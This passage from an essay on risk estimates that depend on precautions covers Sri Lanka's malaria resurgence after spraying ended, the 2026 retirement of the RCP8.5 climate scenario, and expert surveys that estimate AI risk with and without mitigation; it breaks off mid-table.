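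The pneumonia researchers also lacked the records they needed, and they used medical knowledge from outside the dataset to correct the asthma score. Doctors had good reason to think asthma was dangerous for someone with pneumonia, so the low score looked wrong to them. AI risk forecasters have no comparable body of knowledge, and they disagree about how dangerous AI would be without precautions. A low estimate looks right to a reader who already thinks AI is harmless, even if the forecaster reached it by assuming a lot of safety work.

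A doctor who doubts a low risk score can look up what care those patients received, but a reader of an AI forecast would have to ask the forecaster how much safety work it assumes, and the answer would be a judgment, not a measurement.

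## Malaria control cut back after cases had fallen

The pneumonia researchers caught the asthma error before any hospital acted on their models. In Sri Lanka, the government did withdraw a precaution that was keeping a disease rare. Health workers recorded only 17 cases of malaria there in 1963. The government then cut back its control programme, and in 1969 health workers recorded about 538,000 cases.

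### What Sri Lanka cut, and why

The main mosquito species that spreads malaria in Sri Lanka rests indoors after biting, so from 1945 the government sprayed the inside of houses with DDT, a long-lasting insecticide. Most of the counts below come from *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012). The 1953 figure is from *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* (Abeyasinghe, Galappaththy and colleagues, 2012), and the range for 1967–68 is from a 2024 review, *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases*.

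| Year | Malaria cases in Sri Lanka |
|---|---|
| 1946 | 2.8 million |
| 1953 | 91,990 |
| 1963 | 17 (11 of them caught abroad) |
| 1964 | 150 |
| 1967–68 | Between 500,000 and 1.5 million over the whole epidemic (estimates) |
| 1969 | 538,000 |

The government was following the World Health Organization (WHO) plan for eradicating malaria worldwide. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014) describes how the plan worked. A country sprayed heavily for about four years, until fewer than 0.5 people per 1,000 caught malaria each year and tests found no parasites in infants. It then stopped spraying and relied on finding and treating the last cases before the disease could spread. After three years without a local case, malaria counted as eradicated there.

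Sri Lanka's malaria programme seemed well ahead of schedule in 1960, when a survey of a fifth of the island's infants found no malaria. In April 1963 the government stopped spraying except around jungle areas. New cases appeared within months, and although the government resumed spraying where they occurred, the numbers kept rising. *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* (Wijesundere and Ramasamy, 2017) dates the end of widespread spraying to 1964, when the country formally entered the surveillance stage and disbanded many of its spraying teams. Both dates could be right if the government withdrew spraying in steps. According to Abeyasinghe and colleagues, the government also became lax about the surveillance that was supposed to replace spraying.

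The low count was very probably the main reason for the cut. The WHO plan called for spraying to end once counts were low, and Karunaweera and colleagues write that Sri Lanka stopped "given the favorable indicators". WHO's *The story of Malaria-Free Sri Lanka* (2017), written with the country's health ministry, also links the withdrawal to the fall in cases. These are all later accounts, though, and few records from the time survive. Officials also wanted to prevent mosquitoes from becoming resistant to DDT, as they had in Greece, according to a 2020 review, *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria*.

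The government had made the same mistake in 1954, when it reduced spraying because cases were falling, then quickly sent the teams back when malaria rose again. The count of 17 may also have been too low, since WHO attributes the epidemic partly to poor surveillance in jungle areas, where some cases went undetected.

### Resistance, rainfall and money

DDT resistance explains little about how the epidemic started. Researchers first found it in Sri Lanka in 1969, about two years after the epidemic began. Some mosquitoes may have been resistant earlier, but cases began to climb only after the spraying stopped. Resistance did make the cut harder to reverse. WHO credits renewed DDT spraying and better surveillance with containing the epidemic, but the 2020 review found that DDT no longer worked as well. Another epidemic followed in 1975, with about 400,000 cases, and in 1977 the country switched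 to a different insecticide.

Dry weather probably contributed. In the wet south-west of the island, steady rain normally flushes out rivers and streams, but in a drought they shrink into still pools where mosquitoes breed. Sri Lanka had 20 malaria epidemics between 1868 and 1948, according to *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño*, and WHO attributes the regular epidemics before spraying to the weather. Drought was therefore one of the dangers that spraying protected against. A government deciding whether to stop spraying should have expected a dry year sooner or later and included it in r(low), the risk after the cut.

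Money also ran short, partly because malaria had become rare. Richard Feachem, who chaired an international group on malaria elimination, said in an article republished by Medical Xpress (2014) that the country did not keep the programme going because only a few cases were left and other needs were competing for money. Treating the lack of funds as a separate cause from the low number of cases would be double counting.

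Health workers found 800 cases between July and September 1967. The infection reached a gem-mining centre and a place of pilgrimage, and travel helped spread it from there to all the parts of the island where malaria could survive. Nobody can say how many of the half a million cases in 1969 would have occurred if spraying had continued, and Karunaweera and colleagues call the exact reason for the programme's failure unclear. But the end of spraying was new to Sri Lanka, unlike drought and travel.

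Very few people died. Wijesundere and Ramasamy report five malaria deaths in 1969, and the 2024 review gives 58 for the whole epidemic, whereas the epidemic of 1934–35 killed about 80,000 people. *Plasmodium vivax*, a less deadly species of the parasite, caused most infections in the 1960s, and by then government clinics were giving out an effective drug for free. Sri Lanka had cut the measures that prevented infections but kept the treatment that prevented deaths, so how much a cut raises the risk depends on which precautions are cut and which harm is counted.

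### Seventy-five resurgences

Cohen and colleagues searched medical databases and WHO's libraries for reports of similar episodes elsewhere, in which malaria rose for more than one season after control efforts had reduced it. After screening 927 records, they found 75 resurgences in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. They then recorded every cause anyone had suggested for each.

Commentators attributed 68 of the 75 resurgences (91%) at least partly to weakened control programmes. They attributed 44 to conditions that made malaria spread more easily, such as migration or new irrigation, and 24 to resistance to drugs or insecticides. Many resurgences had more than one suggested cause. The programmes had weakened for several overlapping reasons.

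| Suggested reason for the weaker programme | Resurgences, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Lack of money or other resources | 37 (39 in the paper's abstract) |
| Complacency or poor execution | 32 |
| War or disaster | 17 |
| Deliberate halt | 17 |
| Residents stopped cooperating | 7 |
| Unknown | 7 |

Only some of these cases involve mistaking a low number of cases of malaria for a low danger of it. Thailand is a fairly clear example. Foreign donors phased out their support in 1970, after the share of blood tests that were positive had fallen to 1.7%. By 1976 it had risen to 8%. In Swaziland, malaria had become so rare by the 1950s that people no longer saw it as a public health problem. The programme shrank from 36 staff to seven, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed. In the highlands of western Kenya, by contrast, the local government stopped spraying because of the expense, not because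 it thought the danger had passed. Spraying would have cost as much as the district's entire health budget.

Zanzibar's leader, Sheikh Karume, ended a malaria spraying programme because he believed that Africans were "malaria-proof". The belief was false, though his argument wasn't circular. Spraying had cut the share of people infected from 76% in 1957 to under 5% in 1967, but by 1973 it had risen to 54% on Zanzibar's main island.

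Pilot projects give somewhat better evidence about the effect of stopping, because they were temporary from the start. In Garki, Nigeria, the share of people infected fell below 5% during a pilot and returned to around 50% after it ended. In Uganda, malaria came back quickly after a spraying programme ended, and *Resurgent and delayed malaria* reports that control recovered when spraying resumed. Coincidental changes in the weather could explain one such change, but are less likely to explain both.

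The evidence for the 91% figure is thin. Cohen and colleagues did not check whether the suggested causes were correct, and found that only 45 of the 273 suggestions came with any detailed analysis. Weaker programmes were the suggested cause in 27 of those 45 (60%). The figure could be biased in either direction, because people who work for a national programme may be reluctant to blame it, while several members of Cohen's team worked for an organisation that receives money to help such programmes continue.

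More importantly, the review includes only places where malaria came back, so it leaves out any country that cut its programme and stayed free of malaria. The 91% is therefore the share of resurgences that people attributed to weaker control, and it doesn't measure how often weaker control leads to a resurgence. Randomised trials could measure that, but *Modelling the implications of stopping vector control for malaria control and elimination*, from 2017, found no completed trial of withdrawing mosquito control.

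### Where malaria stayed away

Smith, Cohen and colleagues (2013) made part of the missing comparison in *A sticky situation*. They took 99 national programmes that had tried to eliminate malaria (stop all local transmission) and checked which of the countries involved appeared in the list of resurgences.

| Result of the programme | Countries | Countries with a later resurgence |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated malaria | 50 | 4 (8%) |
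| Did not eliminate it | 49 | 36 (73%) |

Few of the 50 successful countries still do much to reduce transmission. These countries still have mosquitoes that can carry the parasite, and travellers keep bringing it in. If low case counts always depended on continuing control, malaria should have returned to most of them.

The parasite now spreads very poorly in these countries, which is why malaria didn't return. Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, the average number of people who catch malaria from each infected person. When it is above 1, the disease can sustain itself, as it once did in all these countries. In the 30 countries with data, health authorities had recorded 249,250 imported cases and only 4,993 local ones, or about one local case for every 50 imported. Smith and colleagues concluded that the potential for transmission had fallen at least 50-fold.

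Several changes may have contributed to the fall in malaria. People moved to towns, where mosquitoes have fewer places to breed. Farmers drained swamps, and families put screens on their windows or closed the gaps under their roofs. The countries that kept malaria out had also been richer when they eliminated it, with average incomes of about $7,600 a person against $2,100 in the others, and had three times as many doctors per person. Wealth can't be the whole explanation, because 14 countries kept malaria out although they were poorer than any of the four where it returned.

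Prompt treatment may explain much of the rest. Someone infected with *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, usually falls ill around the tenth day, while the forms of the parasite that infect mosquitoes take about 12 days to mature. A patient who gets treatment quickly can pass on the infection for only a few days, compared with six to eight months on average for someone who doesn't. Where malaria is common, many people have partial immunity and carry the parasite without feeling ill, so they don't seek treatment. This immunity fades after malaria has been absent for some years, and most people who then catch it become ill enough to seek treatment.

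In a simple model by Smith and colleagues, the same place can therefore settle into either constant malaria or none, depending on its recent history. A country that keeps up mosquito control until immunity has faded can then relax it, but malaria returns if the country stops too early. Where transmission potential is very high, control can never stop completely. This complicates r(m), because the risk after a cut depends on how long the precautions had been in place as well as on which ones remain. *Population-level effects of clinical immunity to malaria* warns that waiting has a drawback too, because malaria that returns after immunity has faded could make people sicker.

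### Evidence that would justify stopping

A low case count, like a low risk estimate, may depend on precautions, so a government that wants to stop spraying needs evidence about how easily malaria would spread without it. The 50-fold fall is such evidence because it comes from countries that had mostly stopped spraying. It would not justify closing their clinics too, because the calculation includes the effect of prompt treatment. Sri Lanka had no comparable evidence in 1963, and the new cases within months of the April decision were a sign that the parasite could still spread easily.

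Sri Lanka eliminated malaria in 2012. Its malaria programme now assesses the danger separately from the number of cases, by tracking how often infected people arrive and how easily local mosquitoes could spread the infection. From 2013 to 2015 it found 180 imported cases, none of which led to a local one. WHO still judged that malaria could spread easily in many parts of the island, though the case numbers alone seem a stronger reason to relax controls than those in 1963. The government kept testing travellers, handing out mosquito nets and stocking water with fish that eat mosquito larvae. In April 2026, WHO still called this preventive work critical because the mosquitoes are still there.

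## The retirement of the worst-case climate scenario in 2026

In April 2026, climate scientists dropped the worst-case emissions scenario they had used since 2011, partly because renewable energy had become cheaper and climate policy had spread. President Trump announced that they had admitted to being wrong, and his administration proposed limits on how federal agencies use the scenario. Some people want to cut climate policy because expected warming has fallen. If policy caused the fall, they are making the same mistake as Sri Lanka, which stopped spraying for malaria because the disease was rare, although spraying was keeping it rare. Researchers disagree about how much of the fall policy caused.

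### What RCP8.5 assumes

RCP8.5 is an emissions pathway, which sets out how much greenhouse gas people might release each year until 2100. Researchers feed such pathways into climate models to see how the climate would respond, and don't present them as forecasts. RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and the 8.5 is the pathway's radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. Radiative forcing measures how far human activity has upset the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off.

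The scenario assumes that governments adopt no climate policy, that the population grows fast, and that coal use grows about fivefold by the end of the century. In it, carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple. According to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated in 2013 that this would warm the world to 4.3°C above pre-industrial levels by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C. The scenario's successor, SSP5-8.5, has the same radiative forcing in 2100 and a best estimate of 4.4°C of warming.

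These assumptions seemed less strange in 2011. Global emissions had risen by 30% over the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%, while clean alternatives were still expensive in most countries. Even so, the scenario was meant to be extreme. Kopp (2026), in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, explains that its forcing matched the 90th percentile of no-policy scenarios published by September 2007. Published scenarios aren't a random sample of possible futures, so this doesn't mean that a world without climate policy had a 10% chance of exceeding that forcing.

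### How a no-policy scenario became "business as usual"

Some research papers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of taking no climate action. Detlef van Vuuren, a leading developer of emissions scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that it had never been a likely outcome. Readers who took it for a forecast overlooked that it assumed no climate policy and that it was near the top of the range even on that assumption.

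In the first section's terms, they treated a high estimate of r(low), the outcome with little or no mitigation, as if it were p, the all-things-considered estimate. People who cite the superforecasters' 0.38% as a reason to cut AI safety work would make the opposite mistake by treating p as r(low).

Reading the scenario as a forecast made the expected damage look worse than it was. It can also make climate policy look more successful than it was, because anyone who thinks the world was heading for RCP8.5 will credit policy with all of the improvement since. It also made a conditional statement look like a failed prediction. The statement "If nobody limits emissions and coal use grows fivefold, the world will warm by about 4.3°C" could still be true after governments have limited emissions and coal use has levelled off.

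Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Guided Civic Revival's *Thank you for your attention to this (RCP8.5) matter*, a blog post by a long-standing critic of the scenario, similarly says that researchers who study the effects of warming often used ready-made scenarios without checking the assumptions. Fisheries scientists were surprised when the blogger explained those assumptions to them, and promised to choose more carefully. He thinks most of the misuse was innocent, but suspects that a few ideologues kept using RCP8.5 to scare people.

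The phrase "business as usual" has since changed its meaning. For RCP8.5, it meant a world with no climate policy. In 2019, Zeke Hausfather and Justin Ritchie used it for a world that warms by about 3°C, which took into account the progress already made in moving away from coal. A reader who compares the two warming estimates without noticing the change might think scientists had found the climate to be less sensitive than they previously thought.

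### The scenarios that replaced it

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. They judged emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible because renewable energy had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies, and emissions had grown more slowly than the scenario assumed. Over the past decade, emissions have followed RCP4.5, a mid-range pathway, more closely than RCP8.5.

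They call a scenario "plausible" if it has a non-negligible chance of happening. They describe this as a subjective judgment and decline to give probabilities. When judging plausibility, they also assume that climate change does no economic damage, which matters most for the high scenarios, where the damage would be greatest.

The new set also drops the most hopeful pathways. Many of the old low scenarios required emissions to fall in the 2020s in a way they haven't, so no new scenario stays below 1.5°C throughout. Chris Smith, one of van Vuuren's co-authors, told McSweeney and colleagues that the lowest new scenario peaks at about 1.7°C.

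| Scenario | Climate policy it assumes | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | None | 4.3°C (average for 2081–2100) |
| SSP5-8.5 | None | 4.4°C (average for 2081–2100) |
| High (2026) | Governments reverse existing policies | About 3.3°C |
| Medium (2026) | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | About 2.8°C |
| Very Low (2026) | Governments cut emissions rapidly | About 1.5°C, after a higher peak |

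The figures for the new scenarios are preliminary. Van Vuuren and colleagues expected warming in the highest scenario to reach "almost 3.5 °C", and Hausfather and colleagues put it closer to 3.3°C. Both figures are central estimates. For the Medium scenario, Hausfather and colleagues give a 5th to 95th percentile range of 2.1°C to 3.7°C and a roughly 2% chance that warming reaches 4°C. For the High scenario, the range extends to 4.4°C. Warming of 4°C is therefore less likely under the new scenarios than under RCP8.5, but still possible.

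### How the Trump administration used the change

On 16 May 2026, Trump wrote on his social media platform that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He said Democrats had used climate activism to scare Americans and push bad energy policies. He presumably meant the IPCC, which had made no such admission and doesn't develop the scenarios. Yandell (2026) points out in *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* that the revision was scheduled and partly reflected progress in moving away from fossil fuels. Trump didn't mention that scientists had also given up on the most hopeful scenarios.

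His allies had objected to RCP8.5 long before scientists dropped it, so its retirement gave the administration a better argument for something it already wanted to do. Project 2025, a conservative policy plan published in 2023, called for the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using the scenario. In May 2025, a White House order on scientific standards criticised federal agencies for relying on it.

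On 25 August 2026, the Trump administration proposed amending the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a 2023 federal report that governments and planners use to prepare for the effects of warming. The proposal came from the U.S. Global Change Research Program, which produces the assessments. *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (Frazin, 2026) reports that officials told agencies not to treat the worst-case scenario as the likely future, as a baseline or even as relevant to policy.

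The programme's director, Matthew Wielicki, gave the scientists' decision as his reason. "This all changed in April of this year," he told Olohan in *White House Ditches Outdated Climate Nightmares For Real-World Policy*. He argued that the scenarios began as stress tests for climate models, but officials came to treat them as the futures to expect. The amendment would require agencies to label findings that rely on worst-case scenarios, and would bar agencies from using those scenarios as the baseline for decisions on funding, regulation or infrastructure.

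Wielicki is right that people had misused RCP8.5. Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University who wants the whole amendment withdrawn, agrees that nobody should treat it as the expected future. But he says the 2023 assessment didn't treat it that way, because it labelled the scenario "Very High" and presented it alongside several lower ones. The amendment is also selective. Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026) note in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* that it adds no warning about the most optimistic scenario.

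Kopp cites projections that give a 0.5% chance of forcing above 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100 and about a 1% chance of forcing below 2.6. He objects that an unlikely outcome can still matter to policy. Engineers design flood defences for rare floods, and regulators test whether banks could survive rare crises. High-emissions runs also help climate scientists study what 4°C of warming would be like, which the world could reach with lower emissions if the climate turned out to be very sensitive.

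The projections behind the 0.5% allow for future changes in climate policy, so the figure is an all-things-considered estimate. Officials can reasonably use it to decide how much weight to give extreme warming in their plans, but it doesn't show that extreme warming would remain as unlikely if governments abandoned climate policy.

That distinction matters for judging the amendment, which covers very different kinds of decisions. Climate scientists call sea walls "adaptation" and reserve "mitigation" for cutting emissions, though both are mitigation in the broader sense used here. A city that builds a lower sea wall because it expects less warming may suffer worse floods if it is wrong, but the lower wall doesn't cause more warming, so acting on the forecast doesn't make it less accurate.

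The Medium scenario assumes that policies in force in 2025 continue. If an agency considering whether to repeal one of those policies, such as an emissions limit, used the scenario to predict warming after repeal, the prediction would still include the limit's effect. The error would be tiny for any single rule, but it would add up if many governments reasoned the same way. Van Vuuren and colleagues describe the scenario as a baseline for judging *new* policies, and it suits that purpose much better.

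The proposal drew about 100 public comments before the deadline of 9 September. The CO2 Coalition, which argues that carbon dioxide emissions benefit the planet, supported it, and a group of state attorneys general opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration wants to revise the latest National Climate Assessment* (2026). On 10 September it was still unclear when the administration would decide. Kopp and Guided Civic Revival disagree about much else, but would both prefer to settle the question through a new assessment. The administration had halted work on the next assessment in April 2025.

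### How much of the fall in expected warming came from policy

Smith says that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that people have made it so by curbing emissions. Germany's environment ministry went further. Investor.bg's *Учените отхвърлят най-мрачния климатичен сценарий*, relaying a Bloomberg report, quotes the ministry as saying that when effective climate policy rules out a scenario, past policy must have made a difference. That is true but adds little, because the dispute is about whether climate policy ruled this scenario out.

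Critics of RCP8.5 say it was never plausible. In 2017, Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario, in which people even turn coal into vehicle fuel once oil runs short. Guided Civic Revival, whose author has written about the scenario with Ritchie and Roger Pielke Jr., says critics had known for a decade that it was implausible. It warns climate scientists not to save face by pretending that only policy and technology moved the world off that path, but accepts that technology, and to some extent policy, made the scenario even less plausible.

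Hausfather and colleagues agree with parts of both accounts. They think that a tripling of emissions may never have been very plausible, but that a doubling was possible. They estimate the effect of policy and technology by comparing three levels of warming in 2100:

- RCP8.5 leads to about 4.5°C.
- The average of the no-policy scenarios in a database compiled for the IPCC's 2022 report is about 3.5°C.
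- The new Medium scenario leads to about 2.8°C.

On these figures, progress in policy and technology lowered expected warming by about 0.7°C. The other 1.0°C of the difference between RCP8.5 and the Medium scenario exists because RCP8.5 was an unusually high no-policy scenario. In Ord's terms, about two-fifths of the apparent fall was causal and the rest evidential.

Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is rough. Nobody can observe the world that would have existed without climate policy, and the right comparison might be higher or lower than 3.5°C. The database also includes some scenarios built after clean energy had begun to get cheaper, so the 0.7°C is probably slightly too small. Another group, Climate Action Tracker, has lowered its projection of warming under existing policies by about 1°C, from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026.

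None of these estimates separates the effect of policy from that of technology, which would be difficult because governments helped make the technology cheap. The US Department of Energy funded solar research in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies paid for larger-scale use in the 1990s and 2000s, and Chinese investment then lowered costs much further. Policy could account for little of the 0.7°C if technology would have improved just as fast without any of this, or for nearly all of it if the improvement depended mostly on governments.

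The argument for cutting climate policy undermines itself only to the extent that policy caused the fall in projected emissions. If RCP8.5 had always been impossible, and neither policy nor technology had changed the world's course, the argument wouldn't undermine itself, but it would still be weak, because the fact that one scenario was too extreme is little evidence of how much warming policy can prevent.

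The estimate by Hausfather and colleagues implies that the argument is partly circular. An opponent of climate policy can fairly say that scientists and journalists who treated RCP8.5 as the expected future overstated the expected warming by about a degree. But climate policy helped cause the further fall in projected warming, from 3.5°C to 2.8°C, so that fall isn't evidence that the world can do without such policy.

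### What reversing the policies would do

A policy's past achievements are an imperfect guide to the harm from cutting it, because some of them can last after it ends. Solar panels that subsidies made cheap will stay fairly cheap if the subsidies end, much as drained swamps helped keep malaria away from some countries after spraying stopped. A government considering cuts needs to know how much warming would follow from reversing policy now, and the new High scenario gives a rough estimate.

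The High scenario is meant to have emissions "as high as plausible". It assumes that governments weaken or abandon their climate policies, perhaps because people oppose wind farms near their homes or worry about jobs in fossil fuel industries. In the version the modellers preferred, nationalism and regional conflict cause international climate policy to collapse. The scenario also assumes that low-emission technology develops slowly, and that renewable energy may stop getting cheaper, for example because the materials for batteries and solar panels become scarce.

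By 2100 the High scenario is about 0.5°C warmer than the Medium one. Hausfather and colleagues expect a larger gap by 2150, with the Medium scenario reaching about 3.7°C and the High scenario roughly matching the old RCP8.5 (presumably its warming in 2100). The High scenario assumes bad luck with technology as well as a rollback, so the half-degree gap doesn't cleanly measure what a rollback alone would add. As Pielke notes, the High scenario explores a possible future and isn't a reference scenario for measuring the others. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that it represents neither business as usual nor a world without policy.

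Someone could also raise a version of the coal objection against the High scenario. In that scenario, the world burns considerably more fossil fuel than companies can extract from known deposits at current prices and with current technology. Van Vuuren and colleagues reply that it burns much less than the estimated total, so higher prices or better technology could make the extra fuel available.

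They put emissions below SSP5-8.5's even if policies are rolled back and technology stalls. If they are right, abandoning climate policy would not make RCP8.5 plausible again this century, and people who say that only continued policy prevents it are overstating their case. A rollback would, however, make the Medium scenario's 2.8°C too low a forecast. Hausfather and colleagues find it ironic that Trump mocks old high-emissions scenarios while restricting new clean energy and ordering coal plants to keep running.

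One projection has already risen after a government withdrew from its commitments. In October 2026, the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by about 2.6°C by 2100 if countries kept their climate pledges, roughly 0.1°C more than it had estimated a year earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026), the agency attributed the rise to the United States' formal withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate change and to revised figures for past emissions. Its projection for the world's current path, which doesn't rely on pledges, stayed at about 2.8°C. Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, more than a year before scientists dropped RCP8.5, so the scientists' decision can't have caused the withdrawal.

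## Two surveys that asked for AI risk with and without mitigation

Climate modellers now publish separate projections for a world that keeps its present policies and one that abandons them, while most AI forecasters still publish a single number. Two recent surveys came closer to the climate approach by asking the same people how likely harm would be under different levels of mitigation. The first covered 24 kinds of AI risk and described the mitigation in one sentence. The second covered only human-caused epidemics and named the safeguards.

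### The Delphi study's two scenarios

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The experts gave their first estimates in September 2025. They could revise them in October and again in November, each time after seeing the spread of the group's answers from the previous round and what others had written. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

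Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people answered for each one. For each of two scenarios, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Under "Business as Usual", organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". Under "Pragmatic Mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

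The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks. Misalignment here means AI systems acting against human goals or values, and competitive dynamics means companies or countries racing one another and releasing unsafe systems.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
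| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. For misalignment, the paper reports only that mitigations lowered the estimate by 8 points to 9%, which implies about 17% under business as usual.

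This study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something the researchers considered comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would reach the threshold if they lost a year's work, even if society gained overall. Because such a catastrophe is much milder than an existential one, the figures can't be compared with Ord's 10% or the superforecasters' 0.38%. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

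The low threshold also hides some of the benefit of mitigation. Another expert thought that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, which comes to over $100 billion in five years. Anyone who believes this should assign catastrophe a very high probability in both scenarios. If mitigation cut the losses from $400 billion to $150 billion, the probability of catastrophe wouldn't change, because both amounts are above the threshold.

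The experts were probably more worried than most of their colleagues, since some had volunteered and all of them rated risks in their own specialties. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that such specialists may be less well calibrated than people with a record of accurate forecasting. As with Ord's two totals, the ratio between the estimates for the two scenarios may be more reliable than either estimate.

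### What the experts took the scenarios to mean

Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short. They worried that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would steer people's answers without meaning much to them, and that a detailed package would bring in policy assumptions that experts might dispute. Six people who tested the survey took the phrase to mean realistic measures for the near future. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may still have imagined different policies, which makes the comparison between the scenarios noisier.

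The experts' written comments suggest that this happened. For dangerous capabilities, one expert listed controls on computing power, compulsory tests before release and a system for reporting incidents. For misalignment, another expected much of the benefit to come from forcing companies to adopt basic security and from slowing down AI progress, which few politicians would call pragmatic. A third, writing about the loss of human autonomy, thought cheap steps such as labelling the origin of content and taking some of it down would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%.

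The words "cost-effective" are a separate problem. One expert objected to them because nobody designs nuclear safety to be cheap. Officials also need to find out whether a measure is worth its cost, but the scenario includes only measures already assumed to be. An expert who thinks that most AI regulation is wasteful could leave it out of the scenario and still report a large fall in risk, which would then not be evidence for the regulation.

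"Business as usual" is also ambiguous, in the way that made Ord wary of the phrase. Existing practices could mean that companies run 2025 tests on 2030 models, or that they keep improving their tests at the usual pace. The instruction to add no further mitigations supports the first reading. But one expert described business as usual in AI security as a world where openings for attack grow faster than companies can close them, which implies that companies keep closing them.

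Estimates fell most for the risks that started high, and Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, mitigation may already be under way, or a high number may have more room to fall. The survey results don't show which of these reasons apply. If experts believed that pragmatic efforts would remove about half of any risk, the biggest risks would automatically show the biggest falls. This would fit the table, where most of the shares are not far from half.

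Higher starting estimates can't fully explain the larger falls, though. The estimated risk from competitive dynamics started lower than that from the concentration of power but fell further, by about 10 points compared with 7. Two experts' comments may explain the difference. One thought there were "very easy things industry can do" to reduce competitive pressure, such as forming a shared insurance company through which developers would police each other. Another doubted that small, pragmatic steps could undo the market dominance of the largest AI companies, and thought it would take regulation on an unprecedented scale. This is only a hint, because the groups of experts who rated the two risks did not fully overlap.

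The second of the three reasons also shows that the scenarios were not clearly separated. Mitigation already under way should count as an existing practice. An expert who included a planned safety test in business as usual would report a lower risk for that scenario, and a smaller reduction from mitigation, than an expert who counted the same test only in the mitigation scenario.

The experts could read each other's comments over the three rounds, which may have brought their ideas of the scenarios closer together, but the procedure didn't require them to agree on one package. One expert noticed that people tended to shift their answers by round amounts, such as 5 or 10 points, and wondered how much of that was habit.

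### The gain from doing more and the loss from doing less

Because business as usual keeps existing practices, the study estimates how much extra mitigation would reduce risk. For dangerous capabilities, the reduction is 9.5 percentage points, from 21.5% to 12%. Someone who wants to cut safety work needs to know how far cuts would raise the risk above 21.5%, which the survey doesn't estimate directly.

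Two experts could both answer 21.5% and 12% in the survey and still disagree about what a cut to present precautions would do. One might think that the precautions achieve nothing, so the risk would stay at 21.5% if they ended. The other might think that the risk would rise to 60% without them.

If mitigation has diminishing returns, as Shah assumed for additional researchers, a cut would add more risk than an equally large increase would remove. A cut as large as the increase the experts had in mind would then add at least 9.5 points, but nobody knows how large that increase was.

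In this survey, "business as usual" includes the voluntary safety measures that AI companies had adopted by autumn 2025 and the regulations that applied to them. The phrase is easy to misread because it sounds like doing nothing, and for RCP8.5 it did mean a world without climate policy. A reader who took 21.5% as the risk with no mitigation would conclude that ending the existing measures adds no risk. People make the same mistake with low all-things-considered estimates, and they could make it here even though the survey was designed to separate two levels of mitigation.

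Saeri and colleagues use the results to argue for more mitigation, pointing out that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. Their two scenarios suit that argument, but the survey didn't include a third in which organisations and governments drop some of their existing mitigation.

Existing practices have also changed since the experts answered. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2026 report in *Time* that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge. To use the 21.5% today, a reader would have to decide whether the experts had been counting on that pledge and whether the pledge mattered.

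### A survey that named the safeguards

The second survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), covered a narrower danger involving large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. More than half of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a news report carried by Wish Pittsburgh.

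The participants first gave an unconditional estimate, then revised it for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026. For two scenarios, in which AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, they also estimated the risk with specific safeguards in place. The table gives the experts' median answers.

| What the experts assumed | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
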